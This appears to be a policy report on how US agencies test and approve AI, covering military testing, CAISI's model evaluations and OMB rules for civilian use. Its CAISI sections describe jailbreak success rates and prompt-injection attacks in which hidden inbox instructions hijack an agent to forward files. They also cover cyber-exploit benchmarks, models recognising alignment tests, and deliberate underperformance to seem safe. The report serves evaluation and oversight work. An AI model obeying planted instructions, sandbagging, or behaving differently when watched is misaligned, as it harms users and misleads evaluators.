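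For the first part, the office runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of open software tools mainly for networks that classify images or detect objects in them. Testers can use the tools to look for faults in a data set, measure how performance falls as images become darker or blurrier, and compare models consistently. This makes repeated testing cheaper, which is especially important for a weapon that engineers must be able to change quickly. But the tools still measure performance on the images testers have, which may include few of the places where the army will fight.

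The directive also requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers play an opponent who tries to deceive, disrupt or take over the system. An enemy who finds the one situation in 10,000 where a detector fails will recreate it, so a low average error rate gives little assurance. Adversarial testing can show that particular weaknesses exist and that a repair has removed them, but it cannot reliably estimate how often an inventive opponent will succeed.

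### The research behind the methods

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to find ways of assuring systems that learn, both during design and in use. One project tested a Boeing neural network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a runway. Fremont and colleagues used a flight simulator to search automatically for conditions that made the network fail (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, 2020). In some of these conditions, the aircraft left the runway entirely. The researchers worked out the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures.

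Later programmes pursue the same goal in different ways. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which Alvaro Velasquez managed when he spoke at the transport workshop, combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning that engineers can check more easily. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. SABER focuses on testing how well military AI withstands attack.

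In another DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Some of these were mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, and that the safety pilots aboard never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The flights show that a team can revise AI on a combat aircraft quickly without giving up safety checks, provided that a person or another safeguard can take over. They don't support a strong claim about reliability, because the software kept changing and even 21 flights without an intervention would be compatible with an intervention rate of one in seven flights.

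In 2023, at the Air Force's request, the National Academies published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. The study committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and recommended that it appoint a general or senior civilian to champion the work. The committee also wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, because a model can get worse when its surroundings change, even if nobody modifies it. This requires testers who understand machine learning and stay with a system after it enters service, but the department soon had fewer testers of any kind.

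### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and to stop using support contractors. He said some of the office's work was not required by law and duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. The department's next budget request went further, proposing to cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft, however, would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

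Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to adoption. It calls for the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It accepts the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not fully behave as intended, because it considers moving too slowly a greater risk. In June, President Trump also directed the military to speed up its use of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

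In July Hegseth created a manager position for uncrewed systems that reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*), and in October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo now sets near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Congress has moved towards more assessment, but on a slower timetable. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a CDAO-led team to assess AI models across the department. The team has until June 2027 to write the framework, with performance standards and test procedures, according to the AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A model released in January 2027 could be in use for months before the department has a common way to assess it. Congress' *FY2026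 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires assessments of major AI systems by 2028 and ends the team by 2030. According to Lawfare, another section gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the department's legal analysis.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next act on 8 December 2026. It includes sections on deputy directors for operational testing, the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, a repository for test and evaluation, and an alternative route through testing for selected programmes (House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The Senate committee's definition of human judgment will become law only if it is in the text that both chambers pass. Enactment would matter because a Secretary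 of Defense can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

### Faster fielding or independent testing

The first argument for testing and accepting AI faster is that the department is slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) that major weapon programmes expect to take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. Software for recognising enemy drones could be useless long before then, because the enemy will have changed its drones. Delay can also lead to deaths, because soldiers keep driving on dangerous roads while driverless trucks are still being tested. Some faults will appear only in the field, however long the tests last.

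These are good reasons to test faster, but weaker reasons to have fewer independent testers. Much of the delay in large programmes comes from design, funding and production, and removing testers doesn't reduce those delays. It may even slow a programme down if 46 people have to do the reviews that 94 used to do.

Independent testing matters because the senior official who accepts the risk sees mostly what the programme has chosen to measure. The programme manager answers for cost and schedule, and under *MIL-STD-882E* also decides whether to pay for software tasks that have not been done. An outside tester can ask for tests under harder conditions, such as with images taken at dusk or a crowded screen at three in the morning. GAO's audits of the F-35 fighter show the risk of buying before testing is finished. The department took delivery of hundreds of aircraft before it had completed operational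 tests, and GAO warned repeatedly that each one delivered before a fault was found might need an expensive repair later.

Supporters of faster deployment can fairly argue that software is much cheaper to repair than a fighter jet, and that an update can reach a thousand trucks overnight. But a bad update can spread just as quickly, as Waymo's school bus fault showed, and no update helps people whom a weapon has already hit by mistake.

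Making testers more independent would not fix missing contract terms. In *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* (2023), GAO found that the department had no common guidance for buying AI. If a contract doesn't include the training data or the right to test the model alone, even excellent testers will arrive too late to get them. Involving testers when the contract is written would probably improve both speed and safety more than adding a long test at the end.

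How much the department shortens testing should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone can stop it. A tool that drafts supply orders can go into use quickly and improve there, since a clerk can correct a wrong order. That approach does not suit the detector in an empty truck or the drone that picks its own targets, and the criticality table already puts software like theirs at index 1. For such systems, the department could keep independent testers and still move quickly by fielding a few units in a limited area and widening their use as evidence comes in.

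## Testing general-purpose AI models

Unlike the Department of Defense, CAISI cannot use contracts to secure the right to test a system, so it gets access to an American model before release only if the developer agrees. Its tests measure a model's dangerous capabilities and how well its safeguards prevent misuse.

### How CAISI gets access

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. According to Axios, the government had renegotiated both to fit the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's directives by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. The agreements allow tests before and after public release, as well as related research. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix what CAISI finds, while later tests cover the version that people use and can include attacks that nobody knew about at release.

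Testing for weapons risks also requires knowledge that a measurement laboratory lacks, much of it classified. In November 2024 the institute set up an interagency taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members came from agencies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy, for example, runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. TRAINS does not seem to have published any test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has shaped CAISI's work.

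CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and change the weights. For its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the models on its own cloud servers and sent no questions to the Chinese developers.

### Choosing a risk and building a task

An evaluation starts by identifying a risk. NIST's second draft of its guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, issued in January 2025, advises developers to begin with threat profiles, which describe a type of attacker and what they might do with the model. A profile might describe a small criminal group that wants to break into company networks but cannot write its own exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). An evaluation based on that profile could test whether the model can write an exploit and whether it can carry an attack through to the end.

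CAISI's tests include ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit in 16 steps, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Partial credit lets evaluators see progress before a model can complete an attack.

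The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

CAISI keeps some tests private so that their questions cannot appear in models' training data. One is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench they scored 44% and 60%. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek V4 Pro's training data included some of the public questions, but this is weak evidence because the two tests also measure different skills.

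Other groups also supply test material. FedScoop reported that DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, is the first to come out of Scale AI's partnership with CAISI. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme uses hidden test data to grade models in selected areas.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so a careless test will understate the danger. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance.

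In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. On mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, a larger difference than that between any of the leading models on those tests.

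Evaluators also have to limit how much work a model may do, or a model could win simply by running for longer. CAISI sets the limit in weighted tokens. A token is a short piece of text, and an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) rereads much of the same text at every step. The weighted total is

$$T = T_{\text{out}} + 0.23\,T_{\text{unique in}} + 0.02\,T_{\text{total in}}$$

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct tokens, but rereading brings its total input to 2 million. It has then used $100{,}000 + 92{,}000 + 40{,}000 = 232{,}000$ weighted tokens. PortBench allows a million weighted tokens. A model that reaches this limit may still be able to do the task with more tokens, and a well-funded attacker could pay for them.

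Safeguards also make it harder to elicit a model's full capabilities. Many developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also add separate filters. When CAISI measured what the strongest American models could do, it used versions with the filters switched off. The public versions have them on, so CAISI's access is a sign of how much the developers cooperate. CAISI left the trained refusals in place for every model, so its scores could still be too low for a model that refuses often.

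### Comparing one model with another

A score of 21% on ExploitBench means little by itself. CAISI usually compares it with the scores of other models, using a method that education researchers developed for exams. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model's chance of solving the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

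A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In the CAISI (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

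CAISI also expresses the gap in months, counting from when an American model first reached the same level. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

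A single ability score can hide large differences between skills. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 93% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it scored 21% against Mythos Preview's 57%. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks, which is more useful for judging the risk of attacks. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, a model four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the lag of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. This supports CAISI's estimate, but the two institutes work closely together, so their findings are not fully independent.

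### Comparing people with and without a model

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Comparing two models cannot show whether either makes an attack easier for a person. A model that answers every question on a chemistry test adds little if the same answers are in a library.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. One group works on a task with the model and a control group works with ordinary resources, such as a search engine. If shares $p_1$ and $p_0$ of the two groups succeed, and each group has $n$ people, the uplift and its standard error are

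$$U = p_1 - p_0, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and 30% succeed with the model while 20% succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27. This result is consistent with the model giving no help, and also with it more than doubling the success rate. The evaluator would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 10 points.

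Trials that measure how much a model helps people do a task are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and a model may be out of date before a trial finishes. The results also depend on who takes part. A model might help a chemistry student work as competently as a technician but give an expert no benefit, or it might help an expert past one difficult step that the student still couldn't complete. For biological and chemical weapons, evaluators also have to use harmless substitute tasks, and success at these may not translate to the real ones.

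NIST published SP 2400-801, its first draft on measuring uplift, on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. CAISI therefore has no final guidance yet on measuring uplift, the measurement that comes closest to answering policymakers' question.

### Reporting the results

NIST AI 800-2, a draft from early 2026, covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI acknowledges that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are only beginning to emerge. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft covers benchmark design and the reporting of results. Its companion, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics.

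CAISI's longer reports give the settings, budgets and error bars, but small differences in method can still change a result. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Six days later, a joint report with the UK institute gave the same model 24% on that benchmark. Neither report explains the difference, which is nearly three times the standard error. The difference hardly affects a comparison with Mythos Preview, which scored 57%, but it could change whether GLM-5.2 passed if a law set the pass mark at 22%.

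### What the published evaluations found

| Model tested | Published | Main tests | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, against four American models | Behind on performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Capability | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the frontier |
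| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, hijacking, safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | ExploitBench and The Last Ones | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber capability | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The 2025 comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak (wording that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The comparison's finding on cost no longer held in 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4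 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability.

Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release.

The GLM-5.2 report shows why safeguards need more than one kind of test. CAISI sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. A criminal who left out the motive would get past the safeguard, but a security engineer testing their company's software might send the same request.

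CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent with someone's email, calendar and documents. In this kind of attack, a message in the inbox contains hidden instructions, such as to forward private files. For each situation, the evaluators used one set of examples to pick the best of 31 public attacks, then measured its success on another set, so that an attack got no credit for happening to work on the examples used to pick it. None of the public attacks hijacked the model. An automated system that kept devising new attacks needed more attempts to hijack it than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than for American closed ones.

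In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one. The result shows that the safeguard is weak, but not that the model can give accurate dangerous information.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how two tests of the same risk can give different impressions. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% but never ran code of its choice, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended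 networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. One success in ten attempts shows that the model can complete the attack, but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Two months later GLM-5.3 went further. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares its ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently. CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 supports their findings on capability but not on how well Claude resists attack.

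### What is public about American models

All six evaluations in the table cover Chinese open-weight models. One likely reason is that CAISI can test and describe open models without permission, while a developer that lends an unreleased model will want its secrets kept. Another is that the government wants to know how fast Chinese developers are catching up.

Less has been published about tests of American models. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, done before the models were released. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer the agent was using about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

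Otherwise, American models appear in CAISI's reports mainly as points of comparison:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |

The American models are more capable than the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on all three tests, so they would be the greater worry if capability were the only danger. The argument for worrying more about GLM-5.2 is that anyone who runs it on their own computers can remove its safeguards, while users of the American models cannot switch off the developer's filters. The public can only partly check this argument, because CAISI has published much less about how well the American safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

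### Capability in a test and harm in use

The Last Ones and ExploitBench are easier than real attacks. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The test also guarantees a path to the target. A real company's network may have no such path, and its staff may notice the intruder early in the attack. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and its patch, so a high score does not show that the model can find unknown flaws.

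Other features of the tests make them harder than a real attack. A criminal can use more tokens than the test allows, combine the model with other tools, and step in when it gets stuck. Someone with an open-weight model can also train it further on hacking. A test score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm a model will do. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how well their targets defend themselves, and whether the defenders have the same model. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. When companies repair these, attackers have fewer to exploit.

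Tests of highly capable agents can go wrong. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which sets out voluntary measures for when an agent breaks the limits set by its operators.

### Models that recognise a test

Alignment evaluations test, for example, whether a model deceives its users when that would help it finish a task. If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, evaluators will learn little about how it normally behaves. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 publication from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

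The figure makes good behaviour weaker evidence, because evaluators have few cases without suspicion to compare, but it does not show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Only about 40 in 1,000 test runs would show no suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 40, the rule of three would support only the claim that it misbehaves in fewer than 7.5% of such cases. Those 40 runs may also be unusual, and a model could recognise a test without giving any sign that evaluators can read.

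Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which affects some of CAISI's tests more than others. A model will almost certainly recognise a hacking puzzle as a puzzle, but this does not distort its score as long as it performs as well as it can. If it performed below its ability, it would seem safer than it is. Evaluators can look for this by checking whether a model fails easy tasks while solving hard ones, or whether a little extra training suddenly raises its score. In safeguard tests, a model might refuse more often when a request looks like a test.

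CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no alignment tests, so models' ability to recognise when they are being tested does little to undermine the findings. It would matter far more if Congress asked CAISI to certify that a model will not act against its users. Evaluators could make their tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work, but models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use.

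### What happens after a bad result

CAISI cannot block a release. When it finds a flaw, it can tell the developer, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, and rely on the developer's wish to avoid a scandal. It can also warn other agencies or publish its findings. These measures may be enough when the developer wants to fix the flaw anyway, but they are less likely to work if the only remedy is to delay a valuable product.

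Even a government that could recall an open-weight model would be too late once people had downloaded the weights. NIST (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after the model's release. The Kimi K3 report came out four days before the planned release of the weights, which was early enough to warn defenders, but the report could not stop Moonshot from releasing them.

The government can also pressure an American company in other ways. In June 2026, Anthropic took its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline at the administration's demand, after a dispute over a jailbreak. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic complied within hours but publicly disputed how serious the jailbreak was, while White House adviser David Sacks blamed the company for declining to fix it on the government's terms. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore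 Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, but Fable 5, the version open to everyone, stayed offline longer.

It is not public whether a CAISI test played any part in the demand. Anthropic had no published threshold showing in advance what would trigger it, and outsiders cannot check whether the jailbreak justified it. SecureWorld also argued that GLM-5.2's release had changed the case for restricting Mythos, and said in its headline that the Chinese model had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to CAISI's figures. Restricting the American models could therefore still have kept some dangerous ability from attackers that summer, though GLM-5.3 had narrowed the gap by September.

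### Voluntary audits and self-regulation

The accord of 29 September 2026 relies on companies to check themselves. Its main advantage is speed, because companies can hire auditors without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Auditors can also examine matters that a CAISI benchmark does not cover, such as who can overrule a safety team.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The deadline for hiring auditors also comes before the deadline for control standards. Until the standards exist, two auditors could inspect similar companies and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

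The senior officials on the Super Intelligence Force can press company leaders and settle disputes between agencies, which a small NIST centre cannot do. However, no statute defines their powers, and a later President could disband the group. Officials who also want American companies to stay ahead of China may find it hard to insist on a delay that would set those companies back.

The arrangement could develop into a self-regulatory body, in which companies jointly write rules and enforce them on one another. American finance has had one for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) inspects brokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar body for AI could pay salaries that the government cannot match and revise its rules as models change, but the established developers might write rules that suit them and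 burden smaller rivals. FINRA can enforce its rules because the law requires most brokers to belong to it. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models, so a self-regulatory body would probably need a statute too.

### Mandatory testing

The bills in Congress would make testing a legal duty instead of relying on developers' permission, and in some cases would require approval before release. The strongest argument for a duty is that voluntary testing fails where the public needs it most, because a developer with something to hide can refuse to sign or withdraw. A developer that cooperates may also lose weeks to a rival that doesn't, whereas a law would delay both equally. A law could also require the government to publish what counts as failing, which would have helped both sides in the June dispute.

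Opponents of licensing can point to weaknesses in the tests. The government has published no capability threshold, its guidance on uplift is a first draft, and small changes in a prompt can move a score by several points. A licence that depended on such scores might keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. Chinese developers could also keep releasing open-weight models, so an American rule would not keep the capability from attackers for long.

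These objections apply much more to requiring approval for release than to requiring access for testing. CAISI can learn from testing a model without a reliable pass mark, as it did when it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Requiring developers to let CAISI test models before release would cover those who refuse to do so voluntarily, and would provide the experience needed to set thresholds later. Requiring approval is harder to defend until evaluators can show that their scores predict harm. The argument from Chinese competition depends on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. If an open-weight model catches up in four months, holding back an American model gives defenders about four months to repair their software, but the delay helps only if they use it to make those repairs.

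## Clearing AI for use inside a civilian agency

A civilian agency normally needs no outside approval to use AI in its own work. It follows *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB issued on 3 April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum kept much of the structure of the Biden administration's rules.

The FAA is a user of AI as well as a regulator. It is deploying a Palantir tool that sifts large amounts of data to predict problems with take-offs and landings, as Pawlyk (2026) reported for Politico after a deadly runway crash in New York. FAA managers could use the predictions to decide which airports need extra controllers or new taxi routes.

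### Deciding whether the use is high-impact

The official in charge must first decide whether the use is high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. A use can be high-impact even if a person checks every output.

The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and safety-critical functions of traffic control systems. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

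"High-impact" is the safer label for the FAA's runway tool, although the FAA could argue that the tool is not a principal basis for any decision because managers also read incident reports and talk to controllers. If managers stop looking closely at airports the tool has not flagged, a missed warning could leave a danger unaddressed. OMB's description of AI risks covers systems that silently fail to act.

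Agencies differ on which AI uses count as high-impact. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Department of Transportation's AI policy, dated the same month, classifies hiring determinations as high-impact. The same screening tool could therefore need an impact assessment at that department but not at another agency.

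These rules do not cover national security systems, such as weapons, or most basic and applied research. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the risk practices.

### The seven practices

A high-impact use must meet seven minimum practices. The last column of the table applies them to the runway tool.

| Practice | What OMB requires | For the runway tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests that reflect real-world outcomes, and a plan to reduce risks | Past close calls that Palantir did not use in development |
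| Impact assessment | A written account of purpose, data, effects and costs, with an independent review | Evidence that the predictions improve on the FAA's existing analysis |
| Monitoring | Tests and periodic human review, where feasible | A new check after a software update or a change of runway layout |
| Training | Regular training on the particular system | Managers learn that an airport without an alert may still be dangerous |
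| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | A named manager decides what to do about each alert |
| Appeal | Timely human review for people affected, when appropriate | Probably little to do, since the tool does not decide about individuals |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Reports from controllers and pilots |

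OMB sets no pass mark for the tests. Suppose the FAA tries the tool on 30 past close calls and it predicts them all. By the rule of three, the FAA can be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 10% of similar events. The FAA must also count false alarms. If 99 out of 100 alerts are false, managers may start to ignore them and so provide little real oversight.

An agency that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data may test the product by querying it, or send test cases to the vendor and get the results back. Sending the cases is the weaker method because the vendor can then train on them. OMB encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained on the test cases.

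The independent reviewer works for the agency but must have had no part in developing the system. The reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk and signs the impact assessment. OMB tells agencies to place the decision to accept the risk at the lowest appropriate level, preferably with someone who is accountable for the results, but it does not set the signer's rank. In military programmes, by contrast, a higher risk requires a more senior signer.

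Several of the practices depend on having enough staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

### Who approves at the Department of Transportation

The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) turns these rules into a sequence:

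1. The office that wants the tool enters it in a central register with its own view of whether the use is high-impact.
2. The department's chief data and AI officer reviews that view before the project gets access to the development and testing environments.
3. If the use may be high-impact, a committee of experts in safety, security, privacy and civil rights advises the officer.
4. The officer decides. The office can appeal to the AI Governance Board, which the Deputy Secretary chairs.
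5. Before deployment, the office submits an impact assessment and a plan to reduce risks, and the officer and the committee must approve both.

The department's production environment blocks a high-impact tool until the officer clears it, but it cannot block tools that run elsewhere. Each high-impact use must also have an alternative that does not depend on AI. For the runway tool, that means keeping analysts who can find dangerous patterns in the incident data without it. If the tool falls out of compliance, the officer has it suspended and the FAA relies on the analysts instead.

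The U.S. DOT policy dated 26 August 2026 changes who would approve this tool. The chief data and AI officer still approves new and high-impact uses elsewhere in the department, together with privacy, legal and security officials. For FAA uses, the officer must delegate approval in line with the FAA's separate legal powers. The policy does not specify who will receive this authority. If it is an FAA official, the FAA will sponsor, use and approve the tool.

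The policy also gives offices six months to disclose AI they already use. If counted from the policy's date, that period ends in late February 2027, almost 11 months after OMB's deadline for high-impact uses. The exact end date is unclear because the policy gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026".

The department will delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days, which could weaken appeals. Staff must first move anything that counts as an official record into another system. If they fail to do so, the exchange behind a decision may no longer exist when someone appeals a month later.

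### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt out when possible.

A waiver exempts a particular use from one or more practices. The chief AI officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations, and cannot delegate that decision. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April 2026. The Department of Transportation's policy lets offices request a waiver of the department's own rules for a "compelling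 business reason". This test is looser than OMB's and cannot replace it.

Agencies also had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for high-impact uses. They must pause any use that does not comply until they fix it, and end it permanently if they cannot adequately reduce the risk.

### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, 69% more than the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. The riskier uses made up 16.5% in 2024, under an earlier and broader definition. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact in 2025 but decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

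Under the earlier rules, agencies could ask for more time to comply. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reports that 206 of the 227 risky uses listed at the time received extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 does not offer extensions, so an agency that was not ready had to obtain a waiver, reclassify the use, return it to a pilot or stop it.

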